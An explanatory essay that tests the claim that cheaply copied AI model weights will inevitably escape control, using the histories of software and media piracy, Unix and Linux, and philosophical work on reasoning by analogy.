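# Near-zero copying cost in software, the internet and AI model weights: what past cases predict

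## What cheap copying is and what it is used to argue

Copying cost is the cost of making and delivering one more copy of a file that already exists. For software, recorded music and films, it has been close to zero since home computers and fast internet connections became common. It is also close to zero for artificial intelligence (AI) models, because a model's weights, which hold its abilities, are stored as a file too. Many people therefore predict that nobody will be able to keep control of an AI model, just as record companies could not stop file sharing and governments could not keep encryption programs inside their borders. They may well be right about some models and some kinds of control, but cheap copying alone does not establish the prediction, and the other facts it depends on differ from case to case.

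### The weights file

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the error smaller (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The final numbers are the model's weights. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, and the developer stores them as a file.

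Disks and networks handle that file the same way they handle a song. It is a long string of bytes, which a machine can copy whatever the bytes encode, leaving the original in place. The file's size is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. A model with 671 billion weights, at one byte each, fills 671 gigabytes and takes about an hour and a half to send over a connection that carries one gigabit per second.

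Creating the file costs far more than copying it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with a first stage of training that occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND singled out the weights for protection because they contain the result of that spending. Someone who steals the file doesn't have to assemble the data, chips and know-how that a rival would need to create it again.

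The thief still needs inference compute, the hardware and time it takes to run a trained model. RAND estimated this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). That price spreads the cost of a machine over everything the machine does, but somebody with a single copy must buy or rent the machine before producing the first token. Each use of the model also adds to the cost, whereas playing a song a second time is practically free. RAND also lists the architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into, though a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

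An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts their use or the developer has not published the training data and code. The weights of a closed model stay on the computers of its developer or the developer's partners, and everyone else uses the model over a network. Bengio and colleagues point out that most open-weight models are not open source, because their developers usually keep the training code and data private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, also requiring the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. These requirements matter in practice because someone who has only the weights cannot run the model until they have found or rebuilt the other parts.

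### Muffett's argument from three precedents

The security engineer Alec Muffett stated the forecast bluntly in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a reply to RAND posted on 30 January 2025. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. Muffett thought this was sound practice for a company's personnel database but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier model weights.

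The essay draws on three precedents but describes only the first in detail: control over the source code of the Unix operating system, control over cryptography, and control over ripped music and films. AT&T, which owned Unix, let universities have the source under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored these and copied and hoarded the code. In about 1995 the open-source system Linux became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix died out. Muffett thought AI was going the same way, but faster. Less than two years after the first public leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs. The essay concludes that protecting weights will matter less over time, that regulation will not preserve anyone's lead, and that a strategy of openness will eventually win. Muffett named China, Japan and India as the countries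 with most to gain. This has held up well for China, as a year later Bengio and colleagues described Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models.

The Unix story mixes two arguments. Copies of the Unix source did escape AT&T's control, but Linux was a substitute its programmers wrote, not one of those copies. Escape and substitution can both make a secret worthless, but they require different things to happen. In the cheap PC example, DeepSeek had released R1, a Chinese model of exactly that size, earlier the same month and put the weights online for anyone to take. The hobbyists' example is therefore good evidence of what follows when a developer gives a model away, but not much evidence about a developer who is trying to keep one to itself.

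RAND and Muffett also disagree less than the essay's title suggests. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that the right level of security depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are available by other means. The remaining dispute is whether a developer can keep control of a model that has no public equal. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, grants that stopping a sophisticated state is very hard, because it has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, but he still considers weights a good target for protection. One reason is their size. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not several terabytes of numbers, and RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

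### The six claims

Arguments like Muffett's tend to run several claims together. There are six worth keeping apart:

- Once an outsider has a copy, more copies cost almost nothing.
- A wanted file spreads widely.
- A file that has spread cannot be recalled.
- Whoever holds a copy can use it.
- Legal limits on distribution fail.
- A copy does nothing until a person uses it.

The claim that more copies cost almost nothing is the closest to a restatement of cheap copying, but it applies to outsiders only once they have a copy. Music easily met this condition because record companies sold copies on the high street. The developer of a closed model sells the model's answers but doesn't give customers the file they would need to copy it.

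Most files cost nothing to copy but never spread. For a file to spread widely, people have to want it more than what they can already get, and somebody has to be willing to store and host it.

Whether anyone can recall a file depends on who has the copies. Once a developer has released weights, according to Bengio and colleagues, there is no way to roll back every copy. But hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can make a model harder to get by taking it down. This is a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions, though motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted elsewhere.

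Using a copy takes inference compute, supporting software and some skill. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), an analysis of the economics of finding and fixing software flaws with AI, points out that open weights do not eliminate cost. The user stops paying for access and starts paying for compute, engineering, maintenance and checking. If a cheaper model produces more false leads, checking them can use up the savings. The claim can still be true, but it depends on who holds the copy and what machines they have.

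Legal limits are much easier to enforce against a company with offices, customers and a bank account than against anonymous individuals. Their success also depends on what the courts will protect. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, so the American right to free speech does not include a general right to distribute them. Muffett called this poppycock and predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. A T-shirt can hold a short program but not several hundred billion numbers, which rather weakens his comparison of weights to code.

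The claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it is more a reassurance about spread than a forecast of it. The claim is true of a weights file sitting on a disk, as it is of a song. It is harder to apply once someone has started the model as an AI agent, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. How much a person is then "using" the copy from hour to hour depends on that system and what its operator has allowed it to do, not on the cost of copying.

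### What entitles anyone to reason from one case to another

Older logic textbooks give argument by analogy a simple form: one thing has a property, a second thing resembles the first, so the second has the property too. For example, music was cheap to copy and escaped control, and model weights are also cheap to copy, so they will escape control too. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that this form yields false conclusions about as easily as true ones. Whales resemble fish in many ways but have no gills. Physicists supposed that light, a wave like sound, also needed a medium to travel through, but they abandoned this medium, the ether, after Einstein. Philosophers have tried to repair the form by adding conditions, such as requiring a causal link between the resemblance and the conclusion. Norton thinks no list of conditions will be long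 enough, because what makes an analogy good differs from case to case.

Norton replaces the form with a fact of analogy, a fact about two systems that entitles us to infer from one to the other. A statement of similarity is not enough, because there is no general law that things alike in some respects are alike in others. Part of the fact must be that the second system (the target) has a property from which the conclusion follows.

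Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo reported points of light in the dark part of the waxing moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, much as peaks on earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy is that the moving dark patterns on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the existence of mountains follows by geometry, and so does their height, because taller peaks light up further ahead of the edge. Galileo calculated that the tallest was four miles high. The argument barely depends on the earth, and Norton remarks that a head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have served just as well. The same resemblance between earth and moon could also lead someone to infer, wrongly, that the moon's sea-like depressions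 contain water.

An analogy can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Norton recounts that when John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later compared the model with experiment, it reproduced the limit at which heavy nuclei split but did badly on the nucleus's energy levels. Similarly, there is no reason to expect the six claims about weights to be all true or all false.

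Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal formula exists but thinks Norton often has the order backwards. People can reason well by analogy before anyone can state the fact that connects the two cases (the "fact of analogy"). The three medians of a triangle meet at a point, so it is sensible to guess that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. The general theorem that covers both comes later, from following up the guess. Bartha's own test is less demanding. The reasoner must explain why the conclusion held in the familiar case and list the factors that mattered. At least one of those factors must have a known counterpart in the new case, and none may be known to be missing. An analogy that passes makes its conclusion plausible, by which Bartha means worth investigating.

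Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts most of this as an account of how people find good analogies, but not as an account of what justifies them. He argues that if no true fact of analogy exists, the inference is a fallacy, however sensible it looked. Both he and Bartha discuss the nineteenth-century physicists who expected the frequencies of light from hydrogen to form whole-number ratios, like the notes of a vibrating string. Bartha considers the idea reasonable until the evidence went against it, while Norton thinks it never had any warrant, because the light comes from quantum jumps and not from anything like a string. I think these verdicts are compatible only because "reasonable to pursue" and "justified" are different standards.

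Norton's standard requires anyone comparing weights with software to name the fact their argument depends on and check whether it is true of the weights. For example, the claim that a file cannot be recalled once it has spread depends on many people, under no common authority, holding complete, working copies. If that is true of a model, the claim holds for that model without any comparison to music or Unix. But if, say, three partner companies hold the only copies under contract, no similarity to music can support the claim.

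Bartha's standard is more useful before the facts are known. Anyone with a pirated song could use it largely because the computer that downloaded the song could also play it. The equivalent condition for weights is that the downloader's own computer can run the model. Small models meet this condition. For a model of several terabytes, somebody has to check, and until they do, the standard allows the comparison with music as a reason to investigate. If home computers cannot run the model, a factor that mattered for music is missing, and the comparison no longer supports the claim that anyone with a copy can use it. Muffett's remark about $1,500 PCs is the only point in the essay that addresses this directly, because it offers a fact about models and the machines that run them rather than a precedent.

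## Pirated music, films and software

People were copying software without paying for it before there was much of a software industry. In February 1976 the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of Californian hobbyists, printed *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (Gates, 1976) in its newsletter. Bill Gates was the 20-year-old co-founder of Micro-Soft (now Microsoft), which had written a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair, an early home computer. He wrote that hundreds of people said they were using BASIC, but fewer than 10% of Altair owners had bought it, and that royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 for each hour of work. He warned that if this went on, nobody would be able to afford to write good software.

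Companies kept writing software even though people kept copying it. Microsoft had about 2,500 developers, testers and managers working on Windows 7 alone, according to *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy* (Athey and Stern, 2015). The business probably survived partly because most legal copies of Windows come with a new computer. The manufacturer installs and pays for the program, and a contract is much easier to enforce against a large manufacturer than against a hobbyist with a paper tape.

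### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers set out why copying was so hard to stop. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, gave the name "darknet" to all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, including cassettes passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) Their argument starts from three assumptions:

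- Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

Most of the argument rests on the first assumption. Copy protection has to hold against every buyer, because a single buyer who breaks it can supply the darknet, where others can download the unlocked file or the tool that unlocked it. Biddle and colleagues called the worst systems "break once, break everywhere", and gave DVD encryption as their example. The code that defeated it spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although developing such tools was in principle a crime under American law. This episode presumably helped inspire Muffett's T-shirts full of model weights.

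A darknet also needs five kinds of infrastructure: a way to add new works (input), a way to deliver copies to users (transmission), devices that can play the files, a way to search, and storage. Here is how three generations of copying met those needs. The second and third were the file-sharing systems Napster and Gnutella.

| Need | Tapes and floppy disks | Napster | Gnutella |
|---|---|---|---|
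| Input | Copying originals with weak protection or none | Ripping CDs | Ripping CDs |
| Transmission | By hand or by post | Internet | Internet |
| Devices that can play the file | Tape players, home computers | Home computers | Home computers |
| Search | Asking friends | An index on Napster's servers | An index spread across users' machines |
| Storage | Tapes and floppy disks | Users' hard disks | Users' hard disks |

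Biddle and colleagues predicted that darknets would suffer some short-term setbacks but could not be eliminated. They saw no technical obstacle to faster and larger darknets. They were less sure about the law, but expected that if the courts closed every global network, people would go back to sharing with circles of friends, as they had with cassettes, this time with broadband, large disks and encryption. A few enthusiasts who belonged to several circles would pass popular titles between them.

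Biddle and colleagues explicitly limited their prediction to "widely distributed" works, meaning those that companies send to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, because the owners of secrets don't usually distribute them that way. Anyone who applies the prediction to a closed model's weights therefore needs another reason to expect a first copy to get out.

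### What the courts could reach

The earliest music sites were easy to target. In the late 1990s people put large collections of songs on ordinary web servers, many of them at universities and companies. Copyright owners sent threatening letters and sued in a few cases, and the sites soon vanished from the mainstream internet.

Napster, which started in 1999, avoided this weakness by leaving the songs on its users' computers. Users sent files directly to one another, and the company ran only the index of who had what. The record companies could still attack that index in court. A court ordered Napster to block particular searches, such as "Metallica", and later to police its network for all copyrighted works. As the index shrank, users left and took their songs with them, which made the network less attractive to everyone else.

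Gnutella had no central index and no company to sue. Anyone could write a program for it, and a newcomer could join with the internet address of just one participant. In practice, though, it was less decentralized than its design suggested. Most users downloaded without sharing anything, so a tiny fraction of machines supplied most of the files. The owners of those machines weren't anonymous, because a lawyer could find the machines' addresses as easily as another user could. Many of the best-connected machines belonged to universities and corporations, which preferred removing them to facing a lawsuit.

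Biddle and colleagues thought legal action could permanently disable only one of the five needs, a search index open to the whole world. They considered storage vulnerable while few people shared files, but expected home broadband to eventually add more hosts. The other needs depended on CD drives, home computers and the internet, which people had for lawful reasons. The court order against Napster shut down the company's index but left the songs on users' disks.

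### Windows 7, country by country

Athey and Stern's study is a good test of the prediction because it measured piracy directly on people's machines. Windows 7 requires a product key, a code meant to prove payment. About three months before the launch, Microsoft sent keys to the big computer makers, and within days somebody had posted Lenovo's online. Microsoft gave Lenovo a new key and made computers using the old one show a black desktop and a warning every thirty minutes. Within weeks, still before the launch, several websites had instructions for getting round these measures.

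Athey and Stern studied a sample of 10 million computers enrolled for automatic Windows updates in 2011 and 2012. Each computer regularly sent Microsoft its product key, manufacturer and rough location. Athey and Stern looked for unambiguous signs of piracy, such as a Dell key on a computer that Dell hadn't made, or a leaked retail key on more than a hundred machines. They counted a copy of Windows as pirated only if it failed every check. They left out companies with bulk licences. People with pirated copies may have been less likely to enrol for updates, so the true piracy rate among the other users was probably higher than the one they found.

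Even so, just over a quarter of the machines ran pirated copies. Twelve keys accounted for more than 90% of the piracy, which fits the idea that once one person breaks the protection, everybody can use the result. Nearly 70% of installed copies of Windows Ultimate, the most advanced version, were pirated, probably because it cost a pirate no more than the basic one.

Low copying costs make it harder to explain the differences between countries. Fewer than 3% of machines in Japan had a pirated copy, compared with nearly 60% in China, Russia and Brazil and nearly 80% in Georgia, although people in all these countries could download the same file of about 10 gigabytes. Piracy was more common where broadband was cheaper, but halving the price was associated with a rise in piracy of only about six percentage points, other things being equal.

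Athey and Stern concluded that the quality of a country's institutions, including the protection of property rights, mattered more to its piracy rate than income did. When they considered income alone, a doubling of income per head went with a piracy rate about ten points lower. When they added measures of institutions, innovation, broadband and interest rates, the effect of income shrank to about two points, too small to distinguish from zero. Moscow and Sydney had almost the same income per head, but the piracy rate was 56% in Moscow and 15% in Sydney.

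That conclusion rests on correlations across 95 countries, and wealthier countries also tend to have better institutions. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* describes a study by the European Union's intellectual property office that did link higher incomes to less piracy. The two results may be compatible, since the EU study covered many kinds of media and compared countries whose institutions differ less than those of Russia and Australia. Either way, how widely a file in demand spread depended partly on the country and its people.

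Athey and Stern also studied the effect of blocking the Pirate Bay, then the largest single source of pirated media, in Britain, India and Finland. They compared the piracy rate among newly appearing machines in each country with the rate in similar control countries. They found no meaningful fall, probably because pirated copies of Windows were available from too many other places.

A longer but less direct series comes from BSA, the software industry's main lobby group. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimates that 43% of the software installed on personal computers was unlicensed in 2013, 39% in 2015 and 37% in 2017. To produce these figures, the market research firm IDC multiplied the number of computers that received software by the number of programs people said they had installed, then subtracted the number of legitimate copies, which it inferred from sales revenue and average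 prices. An error in either total therefore affects the piracy rate.

BSA also has an interest in a high estimate of piracy. The economist Ashish Arora, commenting on Athey and Stern's chapter, dismissed earlier estimates as not credible, partly because of their ties to advocacy. Athey and Stern were less critical of them, because their own data also pointed to widespread piracy. BSA's 2011 rate for Japan (21%) was well above theirs, but its rate for Brazil (53%) was somewhat below theirs, so BSA doesn't simply inflate every country's rate. BSA's rates also cover nearly all PC software, while Athey and Stern's cover only Windows.

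### Copy protection that lasts a few weeks

Biddle and colleagues wrote that people had broken every software protection system deployed by then. They also thought protection could cost a seller money, because a locked file is less useful to an honest customer than the free version. Players similarly complain about Denuvo, a protection system for PC games. According to TechSpot, they often call such systems unfriendly to consumers because the systems can slow games down.

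But copy protection can pay even if someone eventually breaks it. William Volckmann, a researcher at UNC, studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. The German technology site Heise reports in *Games* that over the first twelve weeks, cracked games earned on average 15% less than comparable uncracked games (the median was 20%). The gap narrowed with each week after release. After twelve weeks the games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference, and Volckmann suggested that publishers could then remove the protection at little cost.

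This is consistent with Biddle and colleagues, who expected protection systems to delay copying, but it shows that a delay can be valuable to a seller. A publisher who makes most of the money in the first three months doesn't need protection that lasts forever. The result would be less reassuring for someone trying to prevent harm from a file, since a copy that has lost its commercial value can still be just as usable.

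### From selling copies to selling access

Sellers have since found two ways to live with cheap copying, and they work differently.

Music streaming still sends the song to the listener's device, where people can and do record it. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) found that the leading music piracy sites were mostly "stream-rippers", tools that save the sound from licensed services as a file. So the first assumption of the darknet argument still holds. Streaming weakens the second assumption, because a listener with a cheap subscription and a huge catalogue has little reason to seek out a pirated copy. Biddle and colleagues gave roughly this advice in 2002, when they told sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price.

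When software runs on the seller's own servers, the customer sends requests over the internet and gets back results, but never receives a copy of the program. BSA cited an IDC estimate that such services already delivered 22% of the world's software functionality by 2018. A pirate who wants one of these programs has to break into the seller's computers or write a substitute, and the low cost of copying files makes neither easier. Developers of closed AI models sell access in the same way, though they may not be able to keep the weights secret.

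Subscriptions alone don't have this effect, since many subscription programs still run on the customer's machine, where people can crack them. Most of the remaining software piracy seems to involve programs that run locally. MUSO found that the top sites offered phone apps and PC games, which run largely on the user's device.

MUSO, a company that sells protection against piracy, counts visits to pirate sites. In 2025 visits for music fell by 40% to 8.4 billion, and visits for software fell by 24.5% to 11.2 billion. MUSO attributes the fall in music to streaming and the fall in software to cloud and subscription software. This is plausible over the long run but doesn't fit the timing of the fall in music very well. Music piracy partly recovered between 2021 and 2023, when streaming services were already well established, and it is hard to see why services more than a decade old would cut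 visits by 40% in one year. Visits are also a poor measure of copying, as MUSO points out. One visitor may play a single episode while another downloads thousands of songs.

### Piracy after streaming

Piracy is still common. MUSO counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, about 55 for every internet user, though this was 14% fewer than in 2024. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas, 2026) puts the EU average at 9.2 visits per internet user per month, down from 10.2 in 2023. Television accounted for half of the 2023 figure and music for only 0.6 visits. The EU's intellectual property office, which published these averages, uses MUSO's data, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, so they don't independently confirm MUSO's count.

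The remaining demand for piracy is strongest where legal releases are late or split across several services. Pirated television alone drew 83.4 billion visits. Viewers may need several subscriptions to follow the programmes they want, and some programmes reach their country late. Visits for pirated publications hardly fell, and 73% of them were for manga (Japanese comics), which fans often translate before the official publisher does.

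Biddle and colleagues were right that copying would survive, but its present form would probably have surprised them. They considered central servers a bad way to distribute illegal copies because a court could shut them down. Yet in 2025, 97% of visits for pirated television went to streaming, so most of these viewers relied on somebody else's server and kept no file. Biddle and colleagues also expected people to move to private circles if the courts closed the global networks. The courts did close some, but so many public sites remain that most people have not needed to move.

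The authorities can still close individual sites. Several manga sites grew quickly in early 2025 before enforcement or other disruption hit them, but total visits to piracy sites for publications fell by less than 1% over the year. Britain may be doing better. It dropped from fourth to ninth place for television piracy, and MUSO thinks Britain's long-standing policy of blocking many sites is a likely cause. This policy could well work better than the single bans that Athey and Stern examined, but MUSO had no comparison group to test this.

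Pirated media and software are strong evidence that further copies cost almost nothing once an outsider has one, and that nobody can recall a file that has spread. They also show that wanted files spread widely, but only for works whose owners sold or gave out copies, and even then the piracy rate in one country could be more than twenty times the rate in another. Anyone with a copy could use it because people already owned a suitable player or computer. Legal limits sometimes worked. Courts could close Napster, and companies mostly obeyed the law, but blocking one site had no measurable effect on Windows piracy. Songs and films can't do anything on their own, so they can't test the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it.

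## Unix, Linux and open-source software

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed the operating system Unix around 1970 and soon began giving universities its source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a running program. AT&T had little to lose by this at first. It held a monopoly on the American telephone system, and its agreement with the government prevented it from selling software, according to Cook's *Why AT&T licensed UNIX to universities* (2010). After the government broke up the monopoly in the 1980s, AT&T could sell Unix, but by then many people already had the code.

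### Copying the code

Early Unix licences were cheap and strict. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes one from December 1974 for a university in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. The university paid a $150 administrative fee, could use Unix only for teaching and research, and had to keep the code secret from everyone except the staff and students who needed it. It also had to keep the code's "methods and concepts" secret, even though Unix's creators had already published the concepts in a journal.

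Version 6 of Unix had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, few enough to print. *On the Early History and Impact of Unix* recounts that John Lions, who taught in Australia, put much of it in a booklet for students and wrote a second book to explain it. Only holders of a source licence could get the books. AT&T's 1979 licence for Version 7 no longer let universities teach from the source. *The Daemon, The GNU and the Penguin* (Salus, 2005) reports that people responded by photocopying Lions' commentary wholesale. Dennis Ritchie, one of the two creators of Unix, later said that anyone who wanted to work on the code could usually get it "one way or another", according to Salon (2000).

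Muffett is right that people ignored the licences, but many universities obeyed the new terms and taught only theory. At Carnegie Mellon, two people went on hunger strike until the university bought a full licence for $20,000.

The University of California at Berkeley became the main distributor of improved versions of Unix. Marshall Kirk McKusick, who worked on them, writes in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999) that bootleg copies of one unfinished release multiplied because people were tired of waiting for the final one. But anyone who officially ordered a copy from Berkeley first needed a source licence from AT&T. More than 1,000 sites licensed the 1983 release within eighteen months.

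All this copying did little visible damage to AT&T's business. A bootleg tape let a programmer read and run Unix, but a computer maker couldn't build a product on it without risking a lawsuit. AT&T also seems to have kept enough control over Unix to raise its prices. In September 1983 it charged universities $400 for any version. Five months later it charged $800 for the newest one, plus $16,000 if the university wanted to use it for administration.

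### Replacing the code

Rising licence prices encouraged people to do without AT&T's code. Companies that wanted to sell networking products asked Berkeley for its networking software, which Berkeley and its contributors had written themselves. Berkeley released this code in June 1989 on terms that let anyone change it, sell it and pass it on. Several hundred organisations bought it on tape for $1,000, although several large sites soon offered the same files online for free.

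Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, then asked volunteers to rewrite the rest of the Unix utilities from their published descriptions, without using AT&T's code. The volunteers received only a credit in return, and within eighteen months they had replaced nearly all the important utilities. Bostic, McKusick and Mike Karels went through the kernel, the core of the operating system, file by file and removed what came from AT&T. Six files remained that they couldn't easily rewrite, and in June 1991 they released everything else. Within six months Bill Jolitz had written replacements for the six files and put a complete system for ordinary PCs online.

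BSDI began selling a version of Berkeley's Unix for $995, which it advertised as 99% cheaper than AT&T's. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDI and then the university. The judge refused to stop the sales. Tech Monitor reported that he found no valid copyright in the 1978 version of AT&T's Unix from which Berkeley's code descended. AT&T had left off the copyright notice because its lawyers feared a notice would imply publication and weaken its trade secret claim. Under the January 1994 settlement, Berkeley removed three of 18,000 files. The groups that maintained free versions also had to start again from the approved code, which took them some time.

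Linux has a different origin. When the 1979 licence kept Version 7 out of the classroom, Andrew Tanenbaum, who taught operating systems in Amsterdam, wrote a small system called Minix to use instead. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, was running Minix on a home PC when he began writing the kernel that became Linux. He relied on free programming tools from the GNU project, which was building a free replacement for Unix. In an interview with Meta Magazine (1993), he said that Linux would probably never have happened if Jolitz's system had been available when he started. This suggests that Linux's success was partly accidental, but that some free replacement for Unix was likely anyway.

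Linux went on to replace most commercial versions of Unix. In November 2007 it ran on 426 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, while Unix ran on 30, according to Linux Magazine's *Top 500*. Command Linux's *Linux In TOP 500 Supercomputers Statistics 2026* reports that Linux has run on all 500 since November 2017. Standard support for HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's Unix, ended on 31 December 2025. OSnews' *HP-UX hits end of life today and I'm sad* (2025) attributes the general decline of commercial Unix to Linux and cheap PC hardware. Voss's *The Ones With the Paper* gives more weight, in the case of HP-UX, to Intel's decision to stop making the processor it ran on. Linux had an advantage on both counts because it was free and ran on cheap, widely available machines.

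AT&T lost control of Unix much more because programmers replaced its code than because they copied it. Copying helped by training a generation of programmers and giving Berkeley a working system whose parts it could replace one at a time. The low cost of copying also helped the people writing the replacements. Torvalds said that without the internet, where volunteers could send him code and bug reports, Linux would never have got off the ground.

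### Why open-source software grew

McKusick thought that access to the source turned users into contributors, who fixed bugs, made the system faster and added features. Linux grew the same way. By late 1993 Torvalds had written only about half the code in the kernel, and others had contributed all the networking code. Users who wrote no code also found bugs and suggested features. Contributors didn't need special equipment. Torvalds had done the original work on a home PC with 40 megabytes of disk space.

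Torvalds didn't think these conditions were enough for every program. He thought somebody, usually one person, first had to write a working version, and programmers had to find the project interesting. He doubted that volunteers would soon produce a good word processor, because most programmers found the job boring. Companies later paid for much of the duller work. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites a 2020 survey of open-source contributors in which nearly half said their employer paid them to contribute.

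Open source also protects users if the original author stops working on the software. Jolitz had a full-time job and couldn't keep up with the fixes that people sent in, so within months a group of users took the code and founded NetBSD. A second group founded FreeBSD. Programmers call this a fork, and it works because users have the same code as the author, though not the author's knowledge of it.

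### The same conditions for model weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open AI models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken Unix. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, replied that models like Meta's Llama are much less open than Linux. Their later article, *Untangling AI Openness*, divides an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open. Anthropic, for example, keeps Claude's weights secret but publishes its system prompts, while Mistral released the weights of one model but wouldn't describe its training data. Linux's source code gave programmers nearly everything they needed, whereas an open-weight release supplies one of the eight components and usually parts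 of some others.

A model's weights can't be read like source code, so they don't substitute for the other materials used to build it. A programmer who wants to know why Linux mishandles a disk can find the code that handles disks, change it and predict roughly what will happen. Weights contain no such code because no person wrote them. If a model overuses the word "delve", the cause may be a variety of Nigerian English in its training data, but as Nobel and colleagues point out, outsiders without the data can only guess.

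People can still change a model cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For example, someone could train a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. But training a new version from scratch requires the original data, or an equally good substitute, and the details of the training process. Nobody can recover the data from the weights, because training discards much of it. Nobel and colleagues therefore thought that no outside engineer, however skilled, could have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

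Publishing the data would remove only one of the obstacles. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, emphasises money. Open-source programmers can rewrite the Unix utilities by donating their time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity, and volunteers can't supply a data centre.

Improvements to model weights are also harder to share than improvements to software. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code that makes Linux work well on their chips, and everyone who uses Linux benefits. Linux's maintainers can read each change before accepting it. An improvement to a fine-tuned model changes a mass of numbers, and its author can discover the side effects only by testing. The author also has to redo the work when the original model's developer releases a new one. Many open-source projects use "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes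 a modified version to do so on the same terms. Those licences rely on copyright, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights.

Ordinary computers are enough for some models but not others. IBM's Granite models have 30 billion weights or fewer, and companies can run them on their own machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally.

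### What people can build from weights

Nobel and colleagues probably underrate how much people can do without the original data. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can merge several. The simplest method is to average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, which often preserves some of what each has learned and needs no further training. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI used a more elaborate method to combine a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, and the resulting model could solve mathematical problems in Japanese. So fine-tuners can pool their work, although they have to test the merged model because they can't read it as they would source code.

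Some developers publish their training data and code along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has done this for its OLMo models, which lets another laboratory with enough compute repeat or alter the training. The programs that run open models are ordinary source code, which volunteers can improve as they improved Linux.

Developers have many open models to build on. RedMonk was tracking 96 models in September 2026, and about half were open in some way. Alibaba had recently released a 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify the model and sell the result. DeepSeek's licence for R1 goes further than many by explicitly allowing people to use the model to train other models.

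These methods give a community many variants of a model, but rarely a much more capable successor. Successors have mostly come from other companies that could pay to train their own models. Nobel and colleagues warned that Meta had a monopoly over what followed Llama. This was true of Llama itself, but it didn't stop DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot from building rivals, much as AT&T's control of its own code didn't stop Torvalds. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, though still behind the best closed models. Zuckerberg's forecast that open models would catch up has therefore come much closer to being true than one would expect given the missing conditions. But most of the progress came from companies with large budgets, and the best open models came from China rather than Meta.

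Those companies need a reason to keep paying. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that if he had spent billions on a model, he wouldn't give it away. Nvidia can justify the expense because open models help it sell chips, and a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion helps support several of the Chinese developers. Other companies have become more restrictive. Meta followed Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. Users can keep and adapt the models they already have, but if the funding stopped, they couldn't build successors the way the users of Jolitz's system did unless somebody else paid for the training.

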